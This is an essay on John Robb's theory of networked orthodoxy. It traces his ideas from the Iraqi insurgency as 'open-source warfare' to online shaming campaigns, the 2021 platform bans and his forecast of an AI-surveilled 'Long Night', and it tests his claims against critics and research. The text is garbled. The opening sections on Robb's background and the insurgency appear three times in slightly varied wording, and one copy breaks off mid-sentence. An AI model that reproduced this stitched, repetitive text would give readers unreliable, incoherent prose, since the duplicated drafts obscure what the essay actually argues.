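# John Robb on networked orthodoxy and its enforcement by online mobs, platforms and AI

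## 2004 to 2016: from Iraqi insurgents to American politics

John Robb, an American military analyst who writes the newsletter *Global Guerrillas*, argues that online networks can settle on one set of approved views and enforce it without anyone in charge. Crowds shame dissenters, employers come under pressure to drop them, and platforms remove them. This condition can be called "networked orthodoxy." Robb calls its worst form the Long Night, a future in which AI-driven surveillance narrows public thought to a single orthodoxy and shuts dissenters out.

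Robb's argument began as an attempt to explain why the United States was doing so badly in Iraq. He had been a pilot in Air Force special operations, and in 1995 he became the first internet analyst at Forrester, a technology research firm. He later ran UserLand Software, a small company that did much to popularise blogging. He started the blog *Global Guerrillas* in 2004 and published a book, *Brave New War*, in 2007. In 2019 he told the podcast host Jim Rutt that he had seen something in the Iraqi insurgency that he already knew from the internet (The Jim Rutt Show, *John Robb on Asymmetric & Networked Conflict & Strategy*).

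### An insurgency organised like software

In *The Open-Source War* (2005), an op-ed for the *New York Times*, Robb pointed out that the military reported killing or capturing 1,000 to 3,000 insurgents a month, out of an estimated 12,000 to 20,000, while attacks kept increasing. On those figures, the military had already destroyed the insurgency several times over. Robb allowed that far more Iraqis might be fighting than the Pentagon thought, but he built his theory on the possibility that the insurgency was a kind of organisation that could survive such losses.

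Robb describes a conventional guerrilla movement as a pyramid with a political arm and a military arm. An army can capture people at the bottom, turn them, and work its way up. Iraq had some seventy groups: jihadists of several kinds, nationalists for and against Saddam Hussein, tribes, and criminal gangs. Each was easy to break, and many were enemies who would have fought each other in any other setting. Robb at first called this pattern "the bazaar". *Iraqi Insurgency, Open Source, and the Bazaar* (Crawford, 2006) quotes his early post about how small and potentially hostile networks manage to combine.

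His answer came from open-source software, which anyone may inspect, change and reuse. Volunteers with very different motives work on a project because it offers a "plausible promise", one simple goal that looks achievable. In Iraq the goal was to expel the Americans. The insurgent groups did not need to agree on why they wanted this or what should happen afterwards.

To explain how the insurgent groups coordinated, Robb borrowed a term from the study of insects, stigmergy. An ant that finds food lays a chemical trail on the way home. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it, until the food runs out and the trail fades. In Iraq, news coverage and the insurgents' own videos served the same purpose as the trail. From a successful attack, every other group could learn that a target was open or that a bomb design worked, and they copied it until it stopped working. In an online discussion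 hosted by Lebkowsky (2011), *John Robb on War, Peace, and Resilient Communities*, Robb described tactics as the movement's source code, which groups shared mostly by demonstrating it.

Robb says this let the insurgents adapt quickly. By his account, the Pentagon's $3 billion programme against roadside bombs produced new countermeasures every three to six months, and the insurgents had an answer to each within two weeks. He also told Rutt that they innovated more in six months than the Irish Republican Army had in twenty years. He gave these figures in conversation, more than a decade after the events, and they vary a little. The comparison with the IRA implies a factor of forty, but in a 2025 interview (The Jim Rutt Show's *John Robb on How a Networked Organization Blitzed D.C.*) he said thirty. *"Open Source" Insurgents Rise* (2005), a report on Military.com, gives some support for the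 copying. It relays a case from John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School, in which would-be insurgents in the Sahara asked online for bomb-making advice from Iraq and got it.

I would put less weight on the model as a source of predictions.

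## 2004 to 2016: from Iraqi insurgents to American politics

John Robb, an American military analyst who writes the newsletter *Global Guerrillas*, argues that online networks can settle on one set of approved views and enforce it without anyone in charge. Crowds shame dissenters, employers face pressure to drop them, and platforms remove them. This condition can be called "networked orthodoxy". Robb calls its worst form the Long Night, a future in which AI-driven surveillance narrows public thought to a single orthodoxy and shuts dissenters out.

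Robb's argument began as an attempt to explain why the United States was doing so badly in Iraq. He had been a pilot in Air Force special operations, and in 1995 he became the first internet analyst at Forrester, a technology research firm. He later ran UserLand Software, a small company that did much to popularise blogging. He started the blog *Global Guerrillas* in 2004 and published the book *Brave New War* in 2007. In a 2019 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, *John Robb on Asymmetric & Networked Conflict & Strategy*, he said he had recognised something in the Iraqi insurgency that he already knew from the internet.

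### An insurgency organised like software

In *The Open-Source War*, a 2005 op-ed for the *New York Times*, Robb pointed out that the military reported killing or capturing 1,000 to 3,000 insurgents a month, out of an estimated 12,000 to 20,000, while attacks kept increasing. By those figures, it would have destroyed the insurgency several times over. Robb allowed that far more Iraqis might be fighting than the Pentagon thought, but he built his theory on the other possibility, that the insurgency was a kind of organisation that could survive such losses.

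Robb describes a conventional guerrilla movement as a pyramid with a political arm and a military arm. An army can capture people at the bottom, turn them, and work its way up. Iraq had some seventy groups: jihadists of several kinds, nationalists for and against Saddam Hussein, tribes, and criminal gangs. Each was easy to break, and many would have fought each other in any other setting. Robb at first called the pattern "the bazaar". *Iraqi Insurgency, Open Source, and the Bazaar* (Crawford, 2006) quotes his early post about how small and potentially hostile networks manage to combine at all.

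His answer came from open-source software, which anyone may inspect, change and reuse. Volunteers with different motives work on such a project because it offers a "plausible promise", one simple goal that looks achievable. In Iraq the goal was to expel the Americans. The groups did not need to agree on why they wanted this or what should happen afterwards.

To explain how insurgent groups on the same side coordinated, Robb borrowed the term stigmergy from the study of insects. An ant that finds food lays a chemical trail on the way home, and other ants follow and strengthen the trail until the food runs out. In Iraq, news coverage and the insurgents' own videos served the same purpose. When an attack succeeded, every other group could see that the target was vulnerable or that the bomb design worked, and they copied it until it stopped working. In *John Robb on War, Peace, and Resilient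 Communities*, an online discussion hosted by Lebkowsky (2011), Robb described tactics as the movement's source code, which groups shared mostly by demonstrating it.

Robb says this copying let the insurgents adapt quickly. By his account, the Pentagon had a $3 billion programme against roadside bombs and brought out new countermeasures every three to six months, but the insurgents had an answer to each within two weeks. He also told Rutt that they innovated more in six months than the Irish Republican Army had in twenty years. He gave these figures in conversation, more than a decade after the events, and they vary slightly. Six months against twenty years is a factor of forty, but in a 2025 interview (The Jim Rutt Show's *John Robb on How a Networked Organization Blitzed D.C.*) he said thirty. *"Open Source" Insurgents Rise* (2005), a report on Military.com, gives some support for the copying.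 It relays a case from John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School, in which would-be insurgents in the Sahara asked for bomb-making advice from Iraq and got it.

As a source of predictions the model is weaker. In 2005 Robb saw few fault lines among the insurgents and took the low level of infighting as a sign that they had put the common goal first. By 2011 he was citing the destruction of al-Qaeda in Iraq by other groups as a sign of the same thing, since a network of this kind treats anyone who tries to take control of it as damage. If peace among the groups and war among them both confirm the theory, neither is much of a test.

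### "Money for old rope?"

In a June 2010 interview with the website Boing Boing, Robb linked the financial panic of 2008 to MEND, a loose guerrilla movement in the Niger Delta. MEND's attacks on pipelines and other weak points took a million barrels of oil a day out of production in 2007. Robb argued that this led to the $147 barrel, that the oil price led to American mortgage defaults, and that the defaults led to the panic. He estimated that the attacks cost tens of thousands of dollars and did tens of trillions of dollars in damage, and he put the return on investment at 1,000,000,000%. (His own inputs give a figure about a hundred times larger.) He also expected middle-class life and the social safety net to be nearly gone from the developed world in less than a decade, which did not happen.

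Maria (2010) responded to the interview in *Money for old rope?*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber. She allowed that there might be "still sharp insights" in Robb's work, but complained that he had packaged them to sell in Washington, in a style she called "tech-determinist hyperbole". Technological determinism is the belief that tools determine how people organise and behave. She suggested that Michael Collins, who led Irish guerrillas against the British Empire from 1919, had done much the same without the internet, and the only differences she could see were cheaper communication and bigger systems to disrupt. She also doubted that the American military had been as clueless as Robb claimed, since plenty of officers understood guerrilla war even though the subject was out of fashion. She said she had not read the book and did not plan to.

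Her readers went after the Collins comparison. One, signing as ajay, replied that Collins ran a traditional hierarchy with central command and central supply, and mostly shot people rather than sabotaging infrastructure. Maria answered that Collins had tried, with limited success, to impose order on local units that had formed themselves. Another commenter, PHB, made what seems to me

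## 2004 to 2016: from Iraqi insurgents to American politics

John Robb, an American military analyst who writes the newsletter *Global Guerrillas*, argues that online networks can settle on one set of approved views and enforce it without anyone in charge. Crowds shame dissenters, employers face pressure to drop them, and platforms remove them. "Networked orthodoxy" is a convenient label for this condition. Robb calls its worst form the Long Night, a future in which AI-driven surveillance narrows public thought to a single orthodoxy and shuts dissenters out.

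Robb first developed the argument to explain why the United States was doing so badly in Iraq. He had been a pilot in Air Force special operations, and in 1995 he became the first internet analyst at Forrester, a technology research firm. He later ran UserLand Software, a small company that did much to popularise blogging. He started *Global Guerrillas* as a blog in 2004 and published the book *Brave New War* in 2007. In a 2019 podcast interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *John Robb on Asymmetric & Networked Conflict & Strategy*, he recalled that the Iraqi insurgency resembled something he already knew from the internet.

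### The insurgency as open-source software

In *The Open-Source War* (2005), an op-ed for the *New York Times*, Robb pointed out that the military reported killing or capturing 1,000 to 3,000 insurgents a month, out of an estimated 12,000 to 20,000, while attacks kept increasing. By those figures, the military had destroyed the insurgency several times over. Robb allowed that far more Iraqis might be fighting than the Pentagon thought, but he built his theory on the other possibility, that the insurgency was a kind of organisation that could survive such losses.

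Robb describes a conventional guerrilla movement as a pyramid with a political arm and a military arm. An army can capture people at the bottom, turn them, and work its way up. Iraq had some seventy groups: jihadists of several kinds, nationalists for and against Saddam Hussein, tribes, and criminal gangs. Each was easy to break, and many would have fought each other in any other setting. Robb at first called this pattern "the bazaar". *Iraqi Insurgency, Open Source, and the Bazaar* (Crawford, 2006) quotes his early post about how small and potentially hostile networks manage to combine.

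His answer came from open-source software, which anyone can inspect, change and reuse. Volunteers with different motives work on such a project because it offers a "plausible promise", one simple goal that looks achievable. In Iraq the goal was to expel the Americans, and the insurgent groups did not need to agree on why they wanted this or what should happen afterwards.

To explain how insurgent groups on the same side coordinated, Robb borrowed a term from the study of insects, stigmergy. An ant that finds food leaves a chemical trail, which other ants follow and strengthen until the food runs out. In Iraq, news coverage and the insurgents' own videos served as the trail. When an attack succeeded, the other groups could see that a target was vulnerable or a bomb design worked, and they copied the attack until it stopped working. In *John Robb on War, Peace, and Resilient Communities*, an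 online discussion that Lebkowsky (2011) introduced, Robb described tactics as the movement's source code, which groups shared by demonstration.

Robb says the result was speed. By his account, the Pentagon had a $3 billion programme against roadside bombs and introduced new countermeasures every three to six months, but the insurgents had an answer to each within two weeks. He also said in 2019 that they innovated more in six months than the Irish Republican Army had in twenty years. He gave these figures in conversation, more than a decade after the events, and they vary a little. The 2019 comparison implies a factor of forty, but in 2025, on The Jim Rutt Show's *John Robb on How a Networked Organization Blitzed D.C.*, he said thirty. *"Open Source" Insurgents Rise* (2005), a report on Military.com, offers some support for the copying. It relays a case from John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate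 School, in which would-be insurgents in the Sahara asked for bomb-making advice from Iraq and got it.

The model is weaker as a source of predictions. In 2005 Robb saw few divisions among the insurgents and took the low level of infighting as a sign that they had put the common goal first. By 2011 he was citing the destruction of al-Qaeda in Iraq as a sign of the same priority, since a network of this kind treats anyone who tries to control it as damage. Neither peace nor war among the groups is much of a test of the theory if both confirm it.

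### "Money for old rope?"

Robb made large claims in a June 2010 interview with the website Boing Boing. His main example was MEND, a loose guerrilla movement in the Niger Delta whose attacks on the oil network took a million barrels a day out of production in 2007. Robb argued that this helped push oil to $147 a barrel, that the oil price led to American mortgage defaults, and that the defaults led to the financial panic of 2008. He estimated that attacks costing tens of thousands of dollars had done tens of trillions of dollars in damage, and he put the return on investment at 1,000,000,000%, although his own inputs give a figure about a hundred times larger. He also expected middle-class life and the social safety net to be nearly gone from the developed world in less than a decade, which did not happen.

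Maria (2010) answered the interview in *Money for old rope?*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber. She allowed that Robb's work might contain "still sharp insights", but complained that he had dressed them up in "tech-determinist hyperbole" to sell them in Washington. Technological determinism is the belief that tools dictate how people organise and behave. She suggested that Michael Collins, who led Irish guerrillas against the British Empire from 1919, had fought in much the same way. The only differences she could see were cheaper communication and bigger systems to disrupt. She said she had not read the book and did not plan to.

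Her readers disputed the Collins comparison. One, signing as ajay, replied that Collins ran a traditional hierarchy with central command and supply, and relied on ambushes rather than sabotage of infrastructure. Maria answered that Collins had tried, with limited success, to impose order on local units that had formed themselves. A commenter called PHB challenged the open-source analogy itself, arguing that most open-source projects fail unless a charismatic person at the centre pulls the pieces together.

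The charge of determinism also applies to Robb's later argument. He still starts from the claim that the internet is rewiring how people think, as the printing press once did, and that society will reorganise itself to match. He mostly asserts this premise, and anyone who accepts it will find a networked orthodoxy easy to believe in. The charge that his ideas are not new is less damaging, because his account of online crowds depends on cheap communication, which Maria grants. Her post is about guerrillas, so it has no bearing on whether a few companies that own the channels of public speech could silence people on a large scale.

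### Boyd's levels and Ronfeldt's forms

To extend his analysis from guerrillas to politics, Robb needed a theory of conflict that did not require shooting. He took it from John Boyd, an Air Force fighter pilot who spent his retirement on the briefings in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). Boyd's best-known idea is the OODA loop, in which a fighter observes, orients himself, decides and acts. Whoever completes the cycle faster leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already passed. Robb's comparison of two weeks with three to six months is an example of this difference in speed.

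Boyd also divided conflict into physical, mental and moral levels. Arto's *John Boyd* combines these with the traditional tactical, operational and strategic levels to make a grid of nine boxes. American forces concentrate on the tactical-physical box, while non-state fighters concentrate on the strategic and the moral. In *A Networked-Run World*, an episode of the podcast No Way Out, Robb applied the three levels to American politics. Trump's supporters fought on the mental level, changing the subject so fast that opponents could not settle on a response. Their opponents fought on the moral level, attacking the other side's cohesion by calling association with it evil. Companies and government acted on the physical level by disconnecting people from the systems they used.

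Robb's idea of the moral level differs somewhat from Boyd's. Daily Kos' *Morals as a Means* quotes Boyd as writing that adversaries isolate themselves when they violate codes "they profess to uphold or others expect them to uphold". In that account, the harm comes mainly from the target's own conduct. Robb emphasizes the accusation, which can work whether or not the target has done anything wrong. Boyd partly anticipated this when he asked how to isolate an adversary morally. Whether a shaming campaign counts as warfare or ordinary criticism depends largely on which version one uses.

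The other framework is about how societies make decisions. In *Tribes, Institutions, Markets, Networks* (1996), a paper for the research organisation RAND, David Ronfeldt argued that all societies rest on the four forms of organisation in the title, which matured in that order. Tribes give people identity and belonging but administer badly. Hierarchical institutions such as armies and states can command and administer, but they cannot handle complex exchanges of information as markets can. Networks, which Ronfeldt saw spreading with fax machines and email, let small and scattered groups act together. New forms join the old ones rather than replacing them, and a society does well by combining all four.

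Ronfeldt had advocacy groups in mind and expected networks mainly to strengthen civil society. Robb keeps Ronfeldt's list of forms but drops much of the optimism. Ronfeldt expected networks to take their place as a fourth form beside the others, but in 2019 Robb described networks that reach down into companies and bureaucracies and set their direction. In *The Pursuit of Chaos* (2025), he writes that two political networks took less than a decade to dominate the whole system of decision-making. Ronfeldt also thought that no single hierarchy could rule an increasingly complex society indefinitely. It's unclear why a single network should do better, and Robb partly agrees, since he expects the Long Night to end in failure after a period of stagnation.

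### From Tahrir Square to The_Donald

The 2011 uprisings in the Arab world looked to Robb like the Iraqi insurgency without the bombs. In each country the plausible promise was to remove the dictator. In Egypt, he says, people who agreed on nothing else agreed that President Hosni Mubarak should go, and when prominent figures tried to shift the discussion to constitutional reform, the crowd ignored them. The government could not placate the protesters, because any one concession satisfied only some of them.

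An empathy trigger set such a crowd moving. This is a vivid image or video of a victim that makes viewers identify with the victim against a common enemy. Robb's example in *"Flooding The Zone" and More Strategery* (2025) is Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor who set himself on fire. Robb argues that strangers who share that reaction come to feel something like kinship, which gives the network some of the loyalty of Ronfeldt's tribes.

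*Global Guerrillas* (2007), a review in Small Wars Journal by the retired Marine Frank Hoffman, praised Robb's book as a brilliant synthesis. In January 2011 a sceptical commenter named Dayuhan wrote beneath it that crowds had brought down rulers in Manila in 1986 and Paris in 1789. He argued that if every conflict counts as open-source warfare, the term explains nothing. In September 2011 Robb thought most of the uprisings would succeed, but the results were poor. When Rutt observed in 2025 that Egypt had replaced Mubarak with a worse dictator and Libya had fallen into chaos, Robb conceded that the record was spotty.

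He then applied the model to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Hundreds of groups with different grievances, he says, shared the goal of putting Trump in the White House to disrupt it. They invented slogans, images and lines of attack, and copied whatever caught on. According to Rutt, who had written software to track the pro-Trump Reddit forum The_Donald, users there voted up the best material from fringe message boards. Sympathetic media picked it up, then Fox News did, and Trump broadcast it to everyone. The Democrats had more money and better data, but they ran everything centrally.

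Robb argues that the *Access Hollywood* tape, a recording of crude remarks by Trump released in October 2016, did not defeat him because his supporters saw him as a weapon and so did not judge his character. Ordinary party loyalty would also explain it. Rutt's software counted phrases, which cannot show how many votes they changed. The case also fits the model less well than Iraq does. The Iraqi groups had no leader, but here the promise was Trump himself, who had an enormous Twitter following and chose which of the crowd's inventions to amplify. He was clearly PHB's charismatic person at the centre.

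Once Trump had won, Robb says, the insurgency dispersed and left him to govern alone. Robb had described this weakness in 2005, when he wrote that an open-source community "often falls apart" when it reaches its goal. He considered then whether the United States might defeat the Iraqi insurgents by letting them win, but decided it was too late, because their goal was already shifting from American withdrawal to the collapse of the Iraqi government. So a network can last beyond its original promise if it adopts a new one. In 2019 Robb called the Trump insurgency largely dormant and expected it to revive for the next election.

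A network that dissolves once it succeeds is poorly suited to enforcing an orthodoxy, because enforcement has to continue after the victory. According to Robb, the network that formed against Trump in 2017 was instead held together by a shared moral standard. No election win fully achieves a moral standard, so the network had no comparable point at which to disband.

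## 2016 to 2020: how a network agrees on a moral standard and enforces it

Robb called the network that put Trump in office "the insurgency" and the one that formed against it "the resistance". He later renamed them the Red Network and the Blue Network. The resistance had no leader or founding document, yet its members came to share a moral standard. Robb traces how they formed and enforced it, from the way people read the news to someone losing a job. He gave his fullest account in an October 2020 podcast interview, Voices of VR's *Networked Tribalism*.

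### From the news feed to the tribe

People online receive far more news than they can read. In OODA Loop's *John Robb on the Early Internet, Frameworks to Drive Decision Making*, an interview from June 2020, Robb said that people used to read a book or an article alone and then form an opinion, but now they let most of the news go by and keep the pieces that fit a pattern. For example, someone who sees racism as the key to American politics collects instances of racism. Some patterns belong to one person, but millions of people build the largest ones together.

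A pattern of this kind is hard to disprove. Robb says that when he pointed out that a story people believed was false, they answered that it didn't matter, because the same thing was happening everywhere. He thinks that looking closely at the mistake would have forced them to question the whole pattern and their place in the group. Park MacDougald's UnHerd essay *How Twitter forced us to hate* (2022) applies the idea to that year's truckers' protest in Ottawa, where each side had its explanation ready before the event. Much of the mainstream press connected the truckers to the American far right. The truckers' sympathisers circulated videos of police violence, and the television host Tucker Carlson called Canada a dictatorship.

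An empathy trigger gives the pattern a victim and an enemy. Robb's main example is the video of George Floyd's death in Minneapolis in May 2020, in which the police officer Derek Chauvin kneels on Floyd's neck. In *Empathy triggers*, Robb treats empathy as an involuntary form of communication, older than speech, in which viewers model the victim's state of mind and feel some of the same fear and pain. In person, people learn to filter this out, because a nurse who felt everything her patients felt, for example, could not get through the day. Robb argues that a video in a news feed gets past these filters. He calls the resulting bond with the victim "fictive kinship" and says that viewers feel no empathy for the other side.

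MacDougald adds that older news formats would have surrounded the Floyd video with police statements and expert comment. Online, people immediately treated it as an example of "systemic racism", and their anger spread from Chauvin and his department to the United States as a whole. Right-wing users did the same with footage of looting and arson from the protests. In an anti-immigration example quoted in P2P Foundation's *Tribal Fictive Kinship*, Robb describes how people online came to see a Scottish girl as a daughter or younger sister in danger from immigrant men.

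It is less clear how much of the 2020 protest movement the video explains. Northeastern University's *New book describes how Black Americans used the power of networks* reports that researchers there attribute the scale of the protests to Black Americans sharing their own encounters with racism on social media. Robb himself said at the time, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 005*, that many people had joined because they were sick of the administration and much else.

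Minneapolis later provided something close to a second test. Robb (2026), in *Igniting Minneapolis*, argued that activists in the city were trying to start a national movement against ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, and that the effort wasn't working. The advantages he listed for the 2020 protesters were mostly institutional: the police were passive or supportive, politicians loudly backed the protests, and the major media explained the violence away. This fits poorly with a theory in which the crowd moves first and the institutions follow.

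The members of such a crowd agree mainly on what they oppose. Robb says a traditional tribe, by contrast, has a story about what its members have achieved together. Members of an anti-racist network can agree that a particular person or act is racist, even though they could not agree on what justice means. He calls this kind of group loyalty networked tribalism.

### Finding the offender

In 2019 Robb told The Jim Rutt Show that the resistance was centred on Twitter. He said its users discussed a value until they reached a consensus, then enforced it. When a user spotted a violation and posted it, others added their outrage, and the pressure reached one named person inside a company or government agency.

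P2P Foundation's *Reflexive Conditioning and Control Through Weaponized Social Media* reproduces part of a December 2017 report by Robb that includes some early examples of enforcement. Members of the resistance complained to platforms to get opponents banned, and to the employers and families of people they could identify. They identified some of these people from photographs of that year's torchlit march in Charlottesville. Robb classed these campaigns as physical warfare because they wore down the other network by disconnecting its members. His example of moral warfare was the #MeToo campaign, in which the accused were immediately cut off from society and, he wrote, "fear/anxiety keeps others from coming to their defense".

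Robb does not ask whether the accusations were true. His description also fits an employer who investigates a public accusation of sexual harassment and dismisses the harasser, so it does not distinguish that case from mob rule.

Public shaming can also fail. In June 2020 a crowd in Minneapolis asked the mayor, Jacob Frey, whether he would defund the police. He said no, and they jeered him as he left. Robb compared the scene to China's Cultural Revolution. But Frey kept his position on the police, and the city re-elected him the following year.

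The best evidence for this part of the mechanism comes from Alice Marwick, a communication researcher at the University of North Carolina. For a study published in 2021, she interviewed 28 people who had experienced online harassment and nine who worked on trust and safety at social media companies. *There's No Justice Like Angry Mob Justice*, Grimmelmann's review of the study, describes her model. Someone accuses a target of breaking the group's moral norms, an account with many followers often repeats the accusation, and members of the group send the target abuse. Each message also shows the others that the sender upholds the norm. Grimmelmann contrasts this with the viral argument about the colour of a dress, which stayed mostly civil because nobody's morals were at stake.

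Marwick interviewed an Asian American musician who had criticised a white-owned restaurant for advertising its Chinese food as "clean". Large progressive accounts spread her criticism, and she began to worry about what their followers would do to the owner. Then accounts hostile to progressives picked it up and presented her as the racist. She received hundreds of attacks over several days, and told Marwick that she now rarely discusses racism or politics online.

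Marwick's research supports Robb's sequence of accusation, outrage and silence, but differs from his account in two ways. She found the pattern across the political spectrum and outside politics. In one case the target had written critical essays about a horror novel. She also gives a large role to the accounts that amplify an accusation, and Grimmelmann points out that some of these accounts are famous partly because they keep supplying targets. A swarm that depends on such accounts has more leadership than Robb's comparison with ants suggests.

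Marwick could not find harassers willing to talk to her, so her account of their motives comes from targets and moderators. Her sample also cannot show how common the pattern is. In the cases her interviewees described, harassment usually led to distress and self-censorship, and the interviews provide little evidence of how often a crowd gets someone fired.

William Brady and colleagues studied why people join in moral outrage online. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), they analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users and ran two experiments with 240 participants in total. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. They also adjusted how much outrage they expressed to match what was normal in their network.

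In a 2023 study, Brady and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote particular tweets, and asked other people to judge how outraged the writers were. The readers saw more outrage than the writers reported. In further experiments, this mistake led people to overestimate the outrage of the whole group. This complicates Robb's idea of consensus, because members of a network may be enforcing a standard that most of them hold less strongly than everyone assumes.

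There is less evidence for the earlier steps in Robb's account. He says that social media has rewired how people process news, and that they get a burst of dopamine when they read the group's opinion correctly and of cortisol when they fear getting it wrong. He offers no measurements of either. Brady's results show that approval teaches people to express outrage, which could happen without rewiring. The claims about pattern matching and fictive kinship also rest on Robb's own observation. They are plausible, but the evidence for public shaming does not establish them.

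### Coherence and disruption

The insurgency fought by constantly changing the subject. When someone accused its members of immorality, they denied the claim, distrusted its source or treated it as an attack, and replied with charges of hypocrisy. The resistance worked openly and used its connections in universities, government and the press to show that respectable opinion was on its side.

The contrast does not always hold. Robb's 2017 report describes insurgents who published their targets' private details and threatened them until they went offline. That silences people as effectively as a complaint to an employer, and it needs no moral consensus. Robb thought the left was ahead in forming online tribes because it saw Trump's presidency as a threat to its existence, while the right felt safe as long as he was in office. Kent Bye, the host of Voices of VR, disagreed, arguing that the right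 had built up partisan media over decades.

In 2019 Robb wanted neither network to win. He imagined a political spectrum with China at one end and Russia at the other. In China, he argued, the authorities were enforcing so much coherence that new ideas would count as violations, and the country would stagnate. In Russia constant disruption kept opponents off balance and let Vladimir Putin and his circle enrich themselves. Robb thought the United States was in the best place, between the two, where people could still reach agreement and overturn it.

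In 2020 Robb gave examples of the need for both consensus and dissent. Early in the Covid pandemic, he said, Americans stopped flying and companies sent their staff home before the government told them to, which showed how fast a consensus could work. To show the value of dissent, he said that if platforms had been deleting conspiracy theories at the time of the Iraq war, they might have deleted the suggestion that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

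Those examples are more persuasive than Russia and China. Russia's corruption is older than social media. China's stagnation was a forecast, and Robb granted that China was the more successful of the two. The general point does not depend on either country. People who cannot question a mistaken consensus will take longer to correct it, whether or not they live under a dictatorship.

### Hong Kong and the NBA

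Robb calls political conformity among companies "alignment". His historical model is *Gleichschaltung*, the Nazi programme of 1933 and 1934 that brought private organisations into line with the state. He fears that a network could do the same without a government or a propaganda ministry, because everyone would be afraid of stepping out of line and would turn on anyone who did.

Robb saw an early version of this in Hong Kong during the 2019 protests. By his account, the Chinese government pressed companies to fire employees who took part and to withdraw services from people who supported them. Protesters punished businesses that had sided with the government by defacing their storefronts as they moved down a street.

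The National Basketball Association was his American example. After a team executive tweeted in support of the Hong Kong protesters, the league faced a backlash in China, and Robb and Rutt both thought it gave in. Rutt attributed this to money because the league saw China as its next big market. Although Robb considered the resistance's power over companies dangerous, he could see a use for it here. If the resistance could set the values of American companies, he said, those companies might stand up to Beijing, because giving in would hurt them more at home.

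State coercion and pressure from users differ in what happens to those who refuse. Beijing can arrest people, change the law and close an entire market. In the same interview, Robb mentioned China's re-education camps for Uyghurs, and American users did nothing comparable to a company or its staff. Users can complain, boycott and humiliate people, but a company can ignore them, and an employee it dismisses can look for another job or go to court. The NBA case falls in between, because a foreign government used access to its market against a company it did not otherwise control.

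Robb has two good answers to this. Nobody is in charge of a crowd, so nobody can call off its campaign as a government can. And a platform can exclude someone under its own terms of service, without the constitutional limits that restrain the American government. Both points show that the targets of a crowd lack some protections. The points are stronger if a few companies control most of what a person needs to work and communicate, but in 2017 Robb did not think the platforms were using that power much, and he described them as arms suppliers to both networks.

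### Would rival networks check one another?

Rutt doubted in 2019 that one moral network could dominate. He expected at least two, and probably more, each with its own standard of good behaviour. Robb replied that networks tend to expand and crush any opposition within their space. He expected the struggle to leave two systems, China's and everyone else's, and eventually a single dominant one. Rutt pointed to Scotland and Catalonia as signs that people were breaking into smaller units. Robb thought separation was viable for those places because they would still belong to a larger network with shared values.

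Later in the conversation Rutt tried again. He argued that American elections favour two parties because the candidate with the most votes takes the seat, but nothing similar limits the number of moral networks. Ten groups might try to shame companies, and since they would disagree about what was shameful, none would get its way entirely. He also thought the left would anger too many people to win.

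This time Robb said the right would become almost purely disruptive and would not offer a competing morality, because its members mostly wanted to be left alone. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier reply. If networks crush their rivals, the disruptive network should disappear too, yet Robb was counting on it to stop the other network from going too far.

Rutt was later involved in a case that supports both his view and Robb's. In 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invited the geophysicist Dorian Abbot to lecture on the atmospheres of distant planets. Abbot had co-written a magazine article criticising diversity programmes, and graduate students campaigned against him on Twitter until the department withdrew the invitation. By Rutt's account, the crowd pressured an institution into acting against one person, much as Robb had described. Rutt and other alumni responded by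 founding a free speech group, and he says hundreds of similar groups now exist.

When Robb spoke with Rutt again on The Jim Rutt Show in 2025, he said that the Blue Network had been unable to restrain its own excesses and had provoked a counter-reaction. Rutt had predicted something close to this, but it came only after the Blue Network had, in Robb's view, made its rival almost invisible on the main platforms.

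## 2021 to 2025: the removal of Trump from social media, the Long Night and Musk's purchase of Twitter

In 2017 Robb described the platforms as arms suppliers to both networks, but by early 2021 he thought the platforms had taken over. Trump's supporters broke into the US Capitol on 6 January, and within days Twitter and Facebook suspended the president's accounts. Apple, Google and Amazon cut off Parler, a small social network popular with his supporters.

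Robb told Daniel Kennelly of *City Journal* that year that "networked corporations" now controlled American politics. He expected them to seek legitimacy by allying with activist networks on the left and with the global elite that meets at Davos. When Kennelly asked whether the bans would provoke a political backlash, Robb said he thought not, because people had applauded the bans and because companies that could silence a sitting president could frighten anyone. He added that the companies could threaten to bring Trump back if politicians tried to regulate them.

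That forecast did badly. By September, senators from both parties were attacking a Facebook executive at a hearing where Robb also testified, and in 2024 Trump won the presidency again. The bans are better evidence for the smaller claim that a few companies had taken away a president's main means of reaching the public, and nobody outside those companies had a say.

### Disconnection instead of prison

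Robb gave a fuller account of the Long Night in an October 2021 interview with OODA Loop, *John Robb on Hyper-networked Tribes, Digital Sovereignty, Digital Identity, Digital Rights*. Over twenty years, he said, technology companies had built "a surveillance state in a box" for commercial reasons, and China's government had seen its value early. He thought American politicians wanted to control this system rather than reform it. He expected them to start with unpopular speech, such as the QAnon conspiracy theory and opposition to vaccines, and move on to what people bought and how they behaved at home and at work. Eventually, he said, AI would monitor a billion people's conversations in real time and act on what it found.

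The system could punish people by disconnecting them from online services, so it would not need gulags. In Robb's view, someone who loses access to these services loses nearly all their income and any social life beyond the people they can meet in person. The interviewer, Matt Devost, gave the small example of a middle school hockey team he coached, which communicated through a Facebook page. Losing his account would make it hard to coach. Robb imagined a permanent emergency over climate change in which the system would punish someone for wanting to drive more or use more electricity.

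He called the political arrangement behind this "network fascism". He defined classic fascism as dictatorial capitalism, in which companies still compete a little but all work toward the regime's goals. In China the government now achieves this by controlling networks. Robb expected companies in the United States to act as the government's partners, mostly for progressive goals, because progressive groups were best at putting pressure on both companies and the government.

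This definition leaves out political violence and the cult of the leader, so the word "fascism" is more alarming than the argument justifies. The lock-in is also doubtful, because it requires nearly every service to keep excluding the same person, and Trump, the most prominent target of the 2021 bans, kept control of his party.

Most people don't have a political party behind them. Rutt told Robb on The Jim Rutt Show in 2025 that Facebook had deleted his account the day after Joe Biden's inauguration, along with those of two other administrators of a discussion group about social reform. Facebook allowed no appeal, but it reversed the decision twelve hours later, after the podcaster Joe Rogan protested and Rutt's friends reached people inside the company. Rutt believes the company had tightened its algorithm for the new president. A software error would explain the deletions just as well,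 but a user without Rutt's connections would have had no way to get that corrected either.

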